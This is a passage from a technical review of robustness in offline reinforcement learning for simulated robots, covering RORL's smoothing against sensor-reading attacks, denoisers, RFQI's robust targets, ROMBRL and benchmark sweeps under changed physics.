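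The random attack requires no knowledge of the policy. The action-difference attack requires access to the policy, and the lowest-Q attack also requires access to its Q-functions. Few real adversaries would have this access, so these two attacks are best understood as stress tests.

The results also depend on how hard the attacker searches. The simple attack tries 50 random points in the ball and keeps the most damaging. The stronger one starts from 20 random points and takes ten gradient steps from each. The stronger search makes a big difference in 17 dimensions, where the ball is a cube with 131,072 corners. If the damage grows roughly linearly with the shift, the worst point is one of those corners, and 50 random points are unlikely to fall near it.

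Both searches are greedy, in that they look for the worst error at the current step. The lowest-Q attack partly accounts for later steps, because Q estimates future reward, but that estimate assumes accurate readings from the next step onwards.

### How RORL trains a policy

RORL (robust offline reinforcement learning) starts from SAC-10, a version of SAC with ten Q-functions in which the policy maximises the lowest of their estimates. It adds three training terms that all use shifted copies *ŝ* of recorded states.

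The first term smooths the Q-functions. For a recorded pair (*s*, *a*), let δ = *Q*(*ŝ*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the change in value when the state shifts and the action stays the same. The loss is

$$\max_{\hat{s} \in \mathbb{B}(s,\epsilon)} \left[(1-\tau)\,\max(\delta,0)^2 + \tau\,\min(\delta,0)^2\right]$$

With τ = 0.2, the setting for every task, the penalty is 0.8 × 100 = 80 for a rise of 10 and 0.2 × 100 = 20 for a fall of 10. This asymmetry is a form of pessimism, because overestimating an unfamiliar state's value can draw the policy toward it, while underestimating it does much less harm offline.

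Smoothing has a danger of its own at the edge of the data. Suppose a recorded posture is worth 100 and a slightly steeper lean, missing from the data, leads to a fall and is worth 20. Smoothing pulls the estimate for the steeper lean up towards 100. RORL counters this with an ensemble penalty on shifted states. It samples an action *â* from the current policy at *ŝ* and moves each Q-function towards the target

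$$Q_i(\hat{s},\hat{a}) - \lambda\, u(\hat{s},\hat{a})$$

where *u* is the standard deviation of the ensemble's estimates. If five Q-functions give 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, the squared deviations from their mean average 50, so *u* is about 7.1. With λ = 1, the target for the member at 110 is 102.9. PBRL, an earlier ensemble method, applies the same kind of penalty only at recorded states.

The last term smooths the policy directly. Training finds the shifted state at which the policy's action distribution changes most, and adjusts the policy to reduce that change. In effect, it trains against the action-difference attack. The search during training is cheap, with only 10 or 20 random points per state. (RORL shifts what the networks receive and leaves the recorded next state alone. Methods that perturb next states do so to imitate changed dynamics.)

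The paper's evidence for robustness to attacks is entirely experimental. Under linear assumptions like those in Liu and Xu's work, Yang and colleagues prove that the smoothing term shrinks the uncertainty penalty and so gives a tighter bound than PBRL's on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. But that bound applies only when both policies receive accurate observations.

### Results without an attack

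RORL averaged 85.7 over 15 D4RL datasets with accurate observations. EDAC, another SAC ensemble that forces its members to differ, had a published average of 82.9. EDAC needs 10 to 50 Q-functions to reach that score on Hopper, and it averaged 71.2 when Yang and colleagues reran it with ten, as in RORL.

About two thirds of the 14.5-point gap between the two ten-member ensembles comes from three datasets (Hopper medium-expert, Hopper expert and Walker2d expert) on which some of EDAC's training runs evidently failed. On Walker2d expert, for example, EDAC scored 57.8 with a standard deviation of 55.7 across seeds. RORL's advantage on clean observations is therefore largely due to training reliably with few networks.

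### Results under attack

For the attack tests, Yang and colleagues trained new policies with larger smoothing radii. On the walker's medium dataset, they raised the radius from 0.01 to 0.03 for the Q-functions and the ensemble penalty, and from 0.01 to 0.07 for the policy. The 85.7 average and the attack results therefore describe different policies, and the more robust ones seem to give up some performance. On this walker dataset, the benchmark policy scored 102.4, while the attack-test policy averaged 94.1 under random noise, which had practically no effect on it at any scale. The researchers also attacked their benchmark policies, at scales up to 0.05, and RORL's scores mostly declined more slowly than those of EDAC and SAC-10.

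The main tests raised ε from 0 to 0.3, with ten episodes per policy and four seeds. The table gives the walker's average score over all these values of ε, including scores for versions of RORL with one component missing.

| Walker2d medium | Random | Action difference, sampled | Action difference, gradient | Lowest Q, sampled | Lowest Q, gradient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | 94.1 | 91.0 | 56.9 | 71.0 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
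| No Q smoothing | 92.7 | 91.1 | 57.3 | 62.2 | 40.2 | 68.7 |
| No policy smoothing | 92.8 | 78.7 | 48.6 | 67.1 | 39.3 | 65.3 |
| Ensemble penalty at recorded states only | 74.1 | 70.5 | 44.1 | 46.3 | 26.9 | 52.4 |
| No ensemble penalty | 68.4 | 62.0 | 37.6 | 35.9 | 22.0 | 45.2 |
| SAC-10 | 48.2 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 29.2 | 18.5 | 31.2 |
| EDAC (ten Q-functions) | 95.1 | 68.3 | 37.2 | 62.1 | 35.9 | 59.7 |

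EDAC does as well as RORL under random noise, so a test with random noise alone would have shown no benefit from RORL's training. RORL averages 91.0 when the action-difference attacker samples 50 points and 56.9 when it follows gradients. RORL still outperforms EDAC under the gradient attack, but it is much less robust to that attack than to the sampling one.

RORL had a similar advantage on Hopper, averaging 60.7 against EDAC's 49.9. Its advantage on HalfCheetah was small, with a score of 43.6 against 41.1 for SAC-10 and 40.0 for EDAC. RORL uses no ensemble penalty on HalfCheetah, so its 2.5-point lead over SAC-10 comes from the two smoothing terms alone.

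The lowest-Q attack on each policy relies on that policy's own Q-functions. A jagged Q-function doesn't reliably identify the errors that do real damage, so it can make its own policy look more robust than it is. Yang and colleagues tested for this by swapping the Q-functions between RORL's attacker and EDAC's. At the largest attack scale on the walker, the swap increased RORL's lead over EDAC from 37.3 to 51.2 points, so the standard comparison had apparently favored EDAC.

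The extra training takes a manageable amount of time. On one V100 graphics card, RORL takes 29.6 seconds per thousand training steps on Hopper, compared with 12.7 for SAC-10, 17.9 for EDAC, 32.4 for CQL and 103.0 for PBRL. The full three million steps take about 25 hours for RORL and 15 for EDAC. Using gradient search during training raised RORL's time to 72.7 seconds per thousand steps and gave very similar robustness.

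### Does conservatism impair robustness?

In an ablation of RORL, the walker's average score fell by 26.0 points without the ensemble penalty, 5.9 without policy smoothing and 2.5 without Q smoothing. The ensemble penalty is the most conservative of the three components, yet Yang and colleagues motivate RORL by claiming that conservatism can impair robustness to observation errors.

Part of that 26-point drop is unrelated to attacks. Without the penalty, the policy scores only 68.4 under random noise, so it probably walks less well to begin with. It is fairer to compare how much of its random-noise score each policy keeps under a stronger attack, and by that measure the penalty still helps, but by less than the raw averages suggest. Under the gradient-based lowest-Q attack, full RORL keeps 46 percent and the version without the penalty keeps 32 percent. Under the gradient-based action-difference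 attack, they keep 60 and 55 percent.

Another of their experiments separates the two effects better. RORL policies with six, eight and ten Q-functions performed about equally well without an attack, but the version with ten did considerably better as the attacks grew stronger. Taking the lowest of more estimates is more pessimistic, so in this experiment more pessimism went with more robustness at roughly equal skill.

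The small effect of Q smoothing may be partly due to its low weight in the training loss. Its coefficient is 0.0001, so the smoothing term of 80 in the earlier example adds only 0.008 to the loss. The ensemble penalty in the other example adds about 25 at the start of training, when λ is 1. Yang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that an ensemble of ten is already fairly smooth.

The claim about conservatism is easier to defend in a narrower form. CQL is pessimistic about unfamiliar *actions*, and its training never asks what happens when the *state* is slightly off. In the table, restricting the ensemble penalty to recorded states lowers the average from 71.2 to 52.4, so much of the benefit comes from extending pessimism to nearby states. The CQL demonstration doesn't show that conservatism caused the jagged Q-function, since it includes no comparison with a less conservative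 learner. It does show that CQL became markedly more robust after the researchers added their smoothing loss and kept its conservatism. (*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) argues that conservative training is incompatible with robustness to action perturbations, which is a separate problem.)

### Other defences

RORL's smoothing terms derive from SR²L, a 2020 method for online learning that penalises the policy and Q-function for changing at the worst nearby state. Adding this kind of regularisation to other offline methods has worked less well. With both smoothing terms, EDAC improved slightly at attack scales between 0.2 and 0.3 but did significantly worse overall. IQL improved slightly on the walker and Hopper and hardly at all on HalfCheetah. These results are only weak evidence against the combinations, because Yang and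 colleagues mostly reused existing settings and didn't tune them. They do agree with the HalfCheetah result above, where smoothing alone helped little.

S4RL augments the data by training the Q-functions on altered copies of recorded states, which smooths the functions indirectly. One variant chooses the copies by following the gradient of the Q-function. When Yang and colleagues added S4RL to PBRL, robustness improved slightly on the walker and barely changed on HalfCheetah. They suspect that the altered copies introduce overestimated values that S4RL does not correct.

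Model-based methods such as MOPO use their learned dynamics during training, but the trained policy still acts on the sensor readings, accurate or not. Yang and colleagues left the robustness of these methods to future work. A learned model could also check the sensor readings at deployment by predicting the current state from earlier states and actions.

*DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) builds such a check with a diffusion model, a neural network that removes noise from data in small steps. At each moment, the model receives the noisy reading, the previous action and its own estimates of the preceding states. It produces 50 estimates of the true state in parallel, and any offline policy can act on their average. Each estimate depends on earlier ones, so errors can build up over an episode. To prevent this, training runs the model on its own output for several consecutive steps, which proved necessary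 on Hopper.

Yang and Xu added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the readings. These are CQL's scores:

| Robot and dataset | No noise | Noise | Noise, with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah expert | 93.0 | 7.4 | 40.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 47.0 | 35.6 | 45.8 |
| Hopper expert | 109.1 | 24.3 | 48.8 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 96.9 | 47.5 | 89.1 |
| Walker2d expert | 108.8 | 97.6 | 94.3 |
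| Walker2d medium-replay | 79.9 | 70.8 | 78.7 |

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the policies trained on expert data perform better without noise but much worse with it. This fits the idea that messy data teaches a policy to recover from more situations. The denoiser also works better with medium-replay data, presumably because it too needs examples of a robot stumbling. The walker's expert policy, however, copes well with this much noise.

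RORL's results in the same study are mixed. On Walker2d medium-replay, it scored about 89 at a noise level of 0.15, with or without the denoiser. On HalfCheetah expert, noise of only 0.05 cut its score from 108.5 to 15.4, and the denoiser raised it to 55.7. Yang and Xu apply noise to the raw readings, so their noise levels don't correspond to RORL's ε. RORL's published radii for attack tests cover only the medium datasets, so these policies may have been trained with the small radii used for the benchmark.

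Denoising is harder for a walker than for a video game. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), which trains a policy by reinforcement learning with a diffusion-based denoiser in place, points out that noise on individual pixels mostly produces images the game could never display. A defence can therefore look for valid images nearby. Adding half a degree to a walker's lean, however, usually gives another possible posture, so only the preceding motion can reveal the error. Diffusion models also typically require clean training data, a problem that motivates *ADG* (2025), a method for repairing corrupted offline datasets.

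### Attackers that adapt

An adaptive attacker tailors its errors to the defence in use. Yang and Xu's attacker does this to a limited extent by drawing 20 random shifts, passing each through the denoiser, and keeping the most damaging estimate. On Walker2d medium-replay, CQL scored 78.4 with the denoiser and 19.7 without it under an action-difference attack of this kind. The denoiser didn't always help. On Hopper expert, RORL scored 59.4 with the denoiser and 79.8 without it under the lowest-Q attack.

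The search is weak because it uses only twenty random points and takes no gradient steps. RORL's results suggest that a gradient-based attacker would lower DMBP's scores considerably, at least if it can take gradients through the diffusion model. An attacker might also target the model's memory, because small errors over many steps could gradually move its estimates away from the truth.

Research on online learning has studied stronger attackers that are themselves reinforcement learning agents, rewarded for reducing the victim's total reward over an episode. According to Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, early defences based on smoothness were not robust enough against these attackers. They illustrate the reason with two bridges over a deep valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. The wide bridge is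 the sensible choice in fog, but a policy that merely responds smoothly to its readings can still take the narrow one. Training against a learned attacker teaches the policy to choose the safer route, but this usually requires extra interaction with the environment, and Nakanishi and colleagues exclude offline learning from their scope.

Offline studies of test-time errors have mostly used weaker attacks. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) tests policies at scales up to 0.5, but its action-difference attack targets a separately trained IQL policy, and the readings that most disrupt IQL may not be the ones that most disrupt the policy being tested. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) takes its errors from real-world time series and has no attacker. RORL's gradient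 attack remains the most demanding of these offline tests, but it searches for the worst error only one step at a time.

Offline learning doesn't rule out a stronger test, because only the policy's training is restricted to recorded data. On D4RL tasks, the evaluator has the simulator and could train an attacker against the finished policy for as many episodes as needed.

### Drift, delay and dead sensors

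Real sensor errors are usually more regular than these attacks. Independent random errors partly cancel. The average of 25 uniform draws between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of only about 0.12ε. A walker's momentum averages out some of this noise, which may be why random noise barely affected the ensemble policies. But a tilt sensor that has drifted by ε is wrong by ε in the same direction at every step, so averaging doesn't reduce the error.

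A constant error of this size lies within the attack ball, so a proven worst-case return over the ball would cover it. RORL's scores under particular attacks don't prove a worst-case return, though good scores against strong attacks are encouraging for small drifts. The scores don't cover a drift that grows beyond the tested scale.

Ada and colleagues study offsets that stay fixed during an episode but change between episodes, for example when a robot's joints are calibrated slightly differently each day. They argue that state estimators built for random noise can't reliably identify such errors. If every reading is off by the same amount, the changes from one reading to the next are still correct, so a denoiser may detect little error.

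Their method, FORL, uses those correct changes. Suppose a robot in a maze moves north for three steps and then hits a wall. It must have started three steps south of a wall, whatever its position sensor reports. A diffusion model trained on the ordinary offline dataset turns such histories into candidate positions, and FORL combines these with a general-purpose forecasting model's prediction of the current offset from past ones. In its first few steps, FORL has only the forecast. The standard set-up also assumes that someone periodically measures the true offsets. Ada and colleagues report consistent improvements over competing methods on offline benchmarks with offsets taken from real data.

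A delayed reading is off by however much the robot's state has changed during the delay. If a knee's velocity swings from one standard deviation below its mean to one above in that time, the error is 2 standard deviations, almost seven times the largest ε in RORL's tests. The error is also tiny when the robot stands still and grows as it moves faster, so no single radius describes it well. Smoothness doesn't address this problem, because the right action has changed since the sensor took its reading.

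Yang and Xu simulated dead sensors by setting one to five of the robot's readings (out of 11 on Hopper and 17 on the other two robots) to zero from the second time step onwards. They used the diffusion model to fill the gaps, and with medium-replay data, CQL and RORL then lost little performance. However, the procedure requires knowing which readings are missing, so a robot whose sensor has frozen at a plausible value would first have to detect the failure.

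## Simulated tests under changed physics

Most evidence on dynamics shifts, such as a heavier torso, comes from parameter sweeps. The experimenter trains a policy on data recorded under the nominal dynamics, freezes it, and changes one simulator parameter, such as gravity, friction, joint damping, joint stiffness or the motors' torque range. The policy then runs for perhaps 20 episodes at each setting, and the experimenter plots average return against the size of the change.

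A policy's return at the nominal setting measures its skill, and the slope of the curve measures its sensitivity to the change. A policy whose return falls from 3,000 to 2,000 is fragile, but it still outperforms one that stays at 1,500.

### Robust fitted Q-iteration

Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) repeatedly fits a Q-function to a training target that includes the next state's value. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*. RFQI replaces that value with its worst case over a total variation set of radius ρ.

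This looks impossible to compute offline, because the minimum runs over dynamics that produced none of the data. RFQI gets around the problem with a dual form, a different optimisation that has the same answer. If *V*(*s′*) is the highest Q-value available in the next state, then

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[V(s')] = \max_{\eta \ge 0}\left\{(1-\rho)\,\eta - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P^0}\left[\max(\eta - V(s'),\,0)\right]\right\}$$

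The right side replaces the left side's search over dynamics with a search over a single number η. The expectation on the right involves only the nominal dynamics *P*⁰, so recorded transitions are enough to estimate it.

The worst case moves probability to the lowest-valued state in the whole state space, which nobody can find by search when the space is continuous. Panaganti and colleagues therefore assume there is a fail state, which earns no reward and is inescapable under all the permitted dynamics, such as a robot that has collapsed and can't get up. The formula depends on this assumption, which makes the lowest value zero. The assumption suits Hopper, whose episodes end when it falls, better than HalfCheetah, whose episodes continue whatever its posture.

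Suppose a push-off by Hopper has three possible landings, worth 100, 60 and 20, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The ordinary expected value is 68. With ρ = 0.5, the worst case turns half of the probability into falls, starting with the best landings. It removes all 0.4 from the landing worth 100 and 0.1 from the one worth 60, which leaves 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 22. The dual reaches the same number without considering any other dynamics:

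| η | (1 − ρ)η | Average shortfall below η | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | 22 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.2 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 32 | 18 |

The maximum is 22, at η = 60. Five recorded landings in the right proportions would have been enough to find it.

Each state-action pair needs its own η, so RFQI trains a neural network *g*(*s*, *a*) to supply them all. Training alternates between two steps:

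1. With the Q-function fixed, adjust *g* to minimise the average of max(*g*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s′*), 0) − (1 − ρ)*g*(*s*, *a*) over the dataset. This is the dual with its sign reversed.
2. With *g* fixed, fit the Q-function to the target *r* + γ[(1 − ρ)*g*(*s*, *a*) − max(*g*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s′*), 0)].

Panaganti and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's worst-case return approaches the best achievable as the dataset grows, provided the data cover the states and actions that any policy might visit under the nominal dynamics.

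The implemented version adds these two steps to BCQ, so it chooses only among actions close to those in the dataset. The FQI baseline has the same BCQ-style architecture. The experiments therefore measure what a robust target adds to a learner that is already pessimistic.

### The dual in a deterministic simulator

MuJoCo allows only one landing per push-off. If that landing were worth 60, the best η would be 60 and the worst case would be 0.5 × 60 = 30. In general the worst case is (1 − ρ)*V*(*s′*), which makes the training target

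$$r + \gamma(1-\rho)\,V(s')$$

This is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. The settings for Hopper are γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, which give a discount factor of 0.495, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. The network *g* won't fit *V*(*s′*) perfectly, but any error only lowers the target further.

So on these robots, RFQI is close to BCQ with a very short planning horizon. A short horizon might help an offline learner regardless of changes in physics, because errors in the Q-function build up over fewer steps. Running FQI with a discount factor of 0.495 would test this, but Panaganti and colleagues used 0.99 for both algorithms.

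The robust guarantee doesn't cover most of their sweeps either. A change in joint damping, like a heavier torso, puts the dynamics at a total variation distance of 1 from the nominal dynamics, far outside a radius of 0.5. One test, on CartPole, falls within that radius. In this task, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, they disturbed each command with a probability of up to 40 percent. The next state then differs from the nominal one at most 40 percent of the time, so the distance is at most 0.4.

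### Results of the RFQI sweeps

Panaganti and colleagues trained each algorithm with 20 seeds. The table gives the results for which they state numbers.

| Task and dataset | Change at test time | RFQI | FQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, noisy recordings of a trained policy | 40% chance of a disturbed command | 75% above FQI | – |
| Hopper, authors' mixed dataset | Foot-joint stiffness from 0 to 15 | 3,200 | 1,400 |
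| Hopper, D4RL medium | Joint damping changed by 30% | 3,000 | 1,400 |
| HalfCheetah, D4RL medium | More than 50% change in one swept parameter | 5,500 | 4,300 |

The differences on Hopper are large. With the changed damping, RFQI's return was almost the same as in the unchanged simulator. On CartPole, RFQI matched soft-robust DQN, an online method that has to collect data under several different dynamics. RFQI used 100,000 transitions collected under one set of dynamics.

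However, with D4RL data, RFQI did better than FQI for only six of eleven parameters. These were gravity, joint damping and joint friction on Hopper, and front-joint stiffness, back-joint stiffness and back-joint actuator range on HalfCheetah. The two performed alike when the actuator range or thigh-joint stiffness changed on Hopper, and when the front damping, back damping or joint friction changed on HalfCheetah. Damping produced one of the biggest gaps on Hopper but none on HalfCheetah, so it would be hard to predict from these results which physical changes RFQI handles well.

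Panaganti and colleagues remark that robustness can depend on the offline data, and that changes in a parameter may be very hard to handle if the data don't represent it. Their Hopper results support this. They made the mixed dataset by training a policy with actuators limited to 85 percent of their normal range, then recording a million transitions with 30 percent random actions. Actuator range is the only physical parameter they varied when testing policies trained on each Hopper dataset. In those tests, RFQI did better than FQI with the mixed data and about as well with the D4RL data.

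RFQI also had a tuning advantage over FQI, which has no radius to set. A search over radii from 0.2 to 0.6 selected 0.5 for CartPole and Hopper and 0.3 for HalfCheetah. If the search used returns from the changed simulators, an engineer with only a dataset couldn't repeat it.

### Other divergences and online data

The dual above works only for total variation. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, extended it to a whole family of distances that includes KL and chi-square. They replaced the fixed radius with a price λ for departing from the nominal dynamics:

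$$(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[V(s')] + \lambda\, D(P, P^0)\right\}$$

A large penalty weight λ has the same effect as a small radius. For KL, the minimum equals −λ log 𝔼[exp(−*V*(*s′*)/λ)] under the nominal dynamics. With λ = 50, the three landings in the example are worth about 59, compared with an ordinary average of 68. Every distance in the family has a dual problem with one scalar variable per state-action pair, so the RPQ algorithm can alternate between fitting a dual function and fitting the Q-function, as RFQI does.

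The minimum covers only outcomes that are possible under the nominal dynamics. A deterministic simulator allows just one, so the exact operator is the ordinary Bellman operator and adds no robustness. With MuJoCo recordings, the choice of divergence would therefore matter only if the data were noisy or the networks blurred the outcomes.

RPQ also needs very broad data, covering what any policy might visit under all the models in the robust set. The same paper's second algorithm, HyTQ (hybrid robust total-variation-regularised Q-iteration), relaxes this requirement. It lets the learner act in the nominal environment during training and adds the new transitions to the offline dataset, which then has to cover only what the best robust policy would visit under the nominal dynamics. The new transitions fill gaps in coverage, but they come from the same physics as the offline data. Panaganti, Wierman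 and Mazumdar prove bounds for both algorithms but don't test either across a range of physics parameters.

### Robust world models

RAMBO, from Rigter and colleagues, alternates between updating its policy and updating its learned model of the environment (often called a world model). Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that each update treats the other component as fixed, so the policy may learn to exploit a weakness in the current adversarial model that disappears once the model changes.

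Their method, ROMBRL, treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates a follower's response. The policy is the leader and the model is the follower. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, φ for the model's, and φ* for the worst permitted model given the policy, the return *J* changes with the policy as

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}$$

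RAMBO uses only the first term. The other term accounts for how the worst model will change in response to the new policy. That model is chosen from those whose average KL divergence from the best-fitting model, measured on the recorded state-action pairs, is at most ε. The added term requires second derivatives of a large network, which ROMBRL approximates, and it trains in about the same time as RAMBO. In an ablation on the walker's medium dataset, accounting for the model's response alone helped only slightly. Most of the gain appeared when the update also accounted for how the constraint on the model would tighten or relax.

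As with RAMBO, the theoretical guarantee assumes that the environment in the data is also the one at deployment. The evidence for robustness comes from tests in which Chen, Xu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every state change, with a standard deviation of 5 percent of that change. They call this measurement noise, but it alters the robot's actual motion. These are average scores over nine D4RL datasets:

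| Method | Standard simulator | With 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE (model-based) | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| RORL | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| COMBO (a model-based extension of CQL) | 89.3 | 72.2 |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMBRL's score under noise is impressive, but the other methods' losses are hard to attribute to noise because their standard-simulator scores come from a public repository and may describe different training runs from the noisy scores. EDAC scored 55.2 on Hopper medium-expert with a standard deviation of 41.3 across seeds, which looks more like the result of some training runs failing than of a mild disturbance. RORL scored 24.9 on that dataset and averaged 85.4 on the other eight.

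A follow-up test with 10 percent noise adds to this doubt. For each of four Hopper datasets, Chen, Xu and colleagues retested the strongest competitor from the 5 percent test. Doubling the noise lowered these competitors' average score only from 85.2 to 83.7, and RORL's score on the medium dataset rose from 100.1 to 104.7. The test favours these methods because they were chosen for scoring best with 5 percent noise. Still, if the second 5 percent lowers scores so little, the first 5 percent probably doesn't explain losses of 10 to 25 points.

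Like random sensor errors, this noise also partly cancels over time, whereas a heavier torso pulls the same way at every step.

RFQI had the lowest average of the nine methods in the full noisy comparison, 30.9 over twelve datasets. It scored 41.0 on Hopper medium, whereas in the original RFQI paper's damping sweep it achieved a return of 3,000 with the same kind of data, equivalent to a D4RL score of about 93. The two studies' scores on HalfCheetah medium are much closer, at 40.3 and about 47. The type of disturbance, the implementation or the tuning could explain the Hopper discrepancy, and a score for RFQI without noise would have helped to separate these explanations.

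Chen, Xu and colleagues also tested control of a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion. Their simulator was an ensemble of neural networks that other researchers had trained on operating data from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They generated 111,305 transitions for offline learning by replaying actuator sequences from real operations in the simulator. The policies set the heating power, torque and magnetic field to make the plasma follow recorded trajectories of density, rotation or normalised pressure.

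ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47.1, compared with 68.3 for CQL, 90.4 for EDAC and 167.6 for RAMBO, although EDAC did best on pressure. The transitions were random even before the researchers added noise, so this is a harder test of stochastic control than MuJoCo. The researchers don't report tracking errors without the added noise, so robustness can't be separated from general skill. The same learned simulator generated the data and evaluated the policies, so the test didn't cover differences between that simulator and the real machine.

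### A common set of sweeps

A method's win over baselines is weak evidence when its inventors chose the changes and tuned the baselines. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, reduced this problem by running 20 online and offline algorithms on a common set of tasks. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and the walker, they changed gravity, morphology (the robot's body) and motor strength by 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent in each direction, with five seeds and 20 episodes per setting.

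Robust methods, online and offline combined, scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the mildest changes but only 5.1 points higher under the most severe, where a robot would need the advantage most. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew.

The offline methods show smaller gains when compared with the algorithms they build on. Three methods that add a learned generative model to IQL, including ROMBRL, averaged 9.8 points above the pool of standard methods but only 2.5 points above IQL (95 percent interval −0.3 to 4.9). About three quarters of their apparent advantage therefore came from starting with a strong base algorithm. Only one offline method, designed for observation errors, had a gain over its base algorithm with an interval that excluded zero, and that gain was 3.8 points. This comparison leaves out RFQI, RORL and RAMBO because they had no matching base algorithm.

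Online methods that train in altered environments gained 6.6 points over their base algorithms. They had an advantage because one of them trained on the three MuJoCo robots with gravity, morphology and motor strength varying by up to 10 percent, so its training already covered the mildest test. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that limited data coverage holds the offline methods back, and that conservative updates may also restrict their gains. Their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

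Some of the implementations also disable the mechanism meant to provide robustness. The library's version of ROMBRL sets the Stackelberg coefficient to zero, so the leader's update no longer accounts for how the model will respond. Its version of RAMBO sets the adversary weight to zero on the walker. The small offline gains are therefore fair evidence about these implementations but weaker evidence about the original ideas.

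### Weaknesses of the sweep design

A worn robot may have stiffer joints, weaker motors and slower electronics at once, while a typical sweep changes one of these at a time. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested the strongest online and offline methods in their library on combinations of changes. The offline method was RORL, whose smoothing targets observation errors. The researchers combined changes to the body, motors, external forces and delays on Hopper, and to the dynamics, observations and control rate on a robot arm. Each combination lowered scores more than any of its changes did alone, and both methods fell below half of their nominal scores.

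Researchers can choose parameters and ranges that favour their method. RFQI's sweeps covered mostly different parameters for the two Hopper datasets. A foot-joint stiffness of 15 is also hard to interpret because the nominal value is zero, so the change can't be expressed as a percentage. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests an online learner, avoids the selection problem on Hopper by taking its changes of torso mass and friction from a 2017 study. A shared grid also avoids this problem, but round figures such as 10 and 40 percent don't indicate how much a particular robot is likely to change.

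The amount of training data can matter as much as the method. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that a mild morphology change reduced a Hopper policy's performance by 21.8 percent when it was trained on the full target dataset and by 66.9 percent when it was trained on a tenth of that data.

The way these papers report their results adds further uncertainty. The ROMBRL tables use three seeds, although an appendix mentions five. RFQI uses 20 seeds, which is much better, but its plots shade only half a standard deviation either side of the mean, so the curves look more clearly separated than the individual runs were.

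None of these studies retrains an expert under each changed setting, so it is unclear how much harder the task becomes. For example, RFQI and FQI both perform worse as Hopper's thigh joint stiffens. Panaganti and colleagues favour the explanation that the task gets harder and the data is unrepresentative, but their plots can't confirm it.

Robust training can also lower performance when conditions don't change. ROMBRL scored 3.1 points below MOBILE in the standard simulator and 8.1 points above it with noise. Chen, Xu and colleagues describe the lower score as an expected result of optimising for the worst case. If both differences are accurate, ROMBRL is the better choice only if the robot will meet such noise in more than about 28 percent of its episodes.

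## Comparisons that test whether pessimism helps or hurts

Nearly all the offline methods in these sweeps are pessimistic, so the sweeps can't show whether pessimism itself makes a policy more or less robust. Testing that requires comparing these methods with learners that are less pessimistic or not pessimistic at all.

### Margin or inexperience

Pessimism may help by keeping a policy close to behaviour that is common in its training data, which can probably tolerate small changes. For example, if a walking robot loses 5% of the torque in one knee, it takes a slightly shorter step and lands in a posture that the data still covers.

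Pessimism may also hurt by leaving the policy without experience of recovery. If a walker's knee loses 30 percent of its torque, the walker may end up in a posture that the recordings don't contain. Levine and colleagues warn that a policy in such an unfamiliar state can keep making mistakes for the rest of the trial. An online learner, by contrast, has fallen many times during training and learned from those falls.

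But the lack of recoveries comes mainly from the data. A learner with no pessimism would learn just as little about stumbling from the same recordings of an expert that never stumbles. Pessimism is a separate obstacle because it discourages the policy from trying actions that aren't in the recordings. Comparisons of offline and online learning usually change both the data and the pessimism.

### Separating pessimism from narrow data

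A clean experiment would vary pessimism and the training data independently. An experimenter could train TD3+BC policies on each of two datasets, using several values of λ, the weight on estimated value. One dataset would come from an expert controlling the robot undisturbed. The other would come from the same expert while someone pushes the robot at random, so that it also contains recoveries. The experimenter would then test every policy under the same faults.

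Policies that stay closer to the recorded actions should lose less performance under faults if pessimism provides a safety margin, and more if it blocks recovery. If narrow data is the main problem, changing λ should have little effect and the second dataset should help at every setting. Staying close to the recorded actions also does less harm when the recordings include recoveries, so the experiment needs to test every combination of λ and dataset.

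The strength of pessimism also affects how well a policy performs in the unchanged simulator. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022) note in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that conservative methods are often sensitive to this setting and can fail if it is slightly off. A fair comparison therefore needs policies with similar returns in the unchanged simulator.

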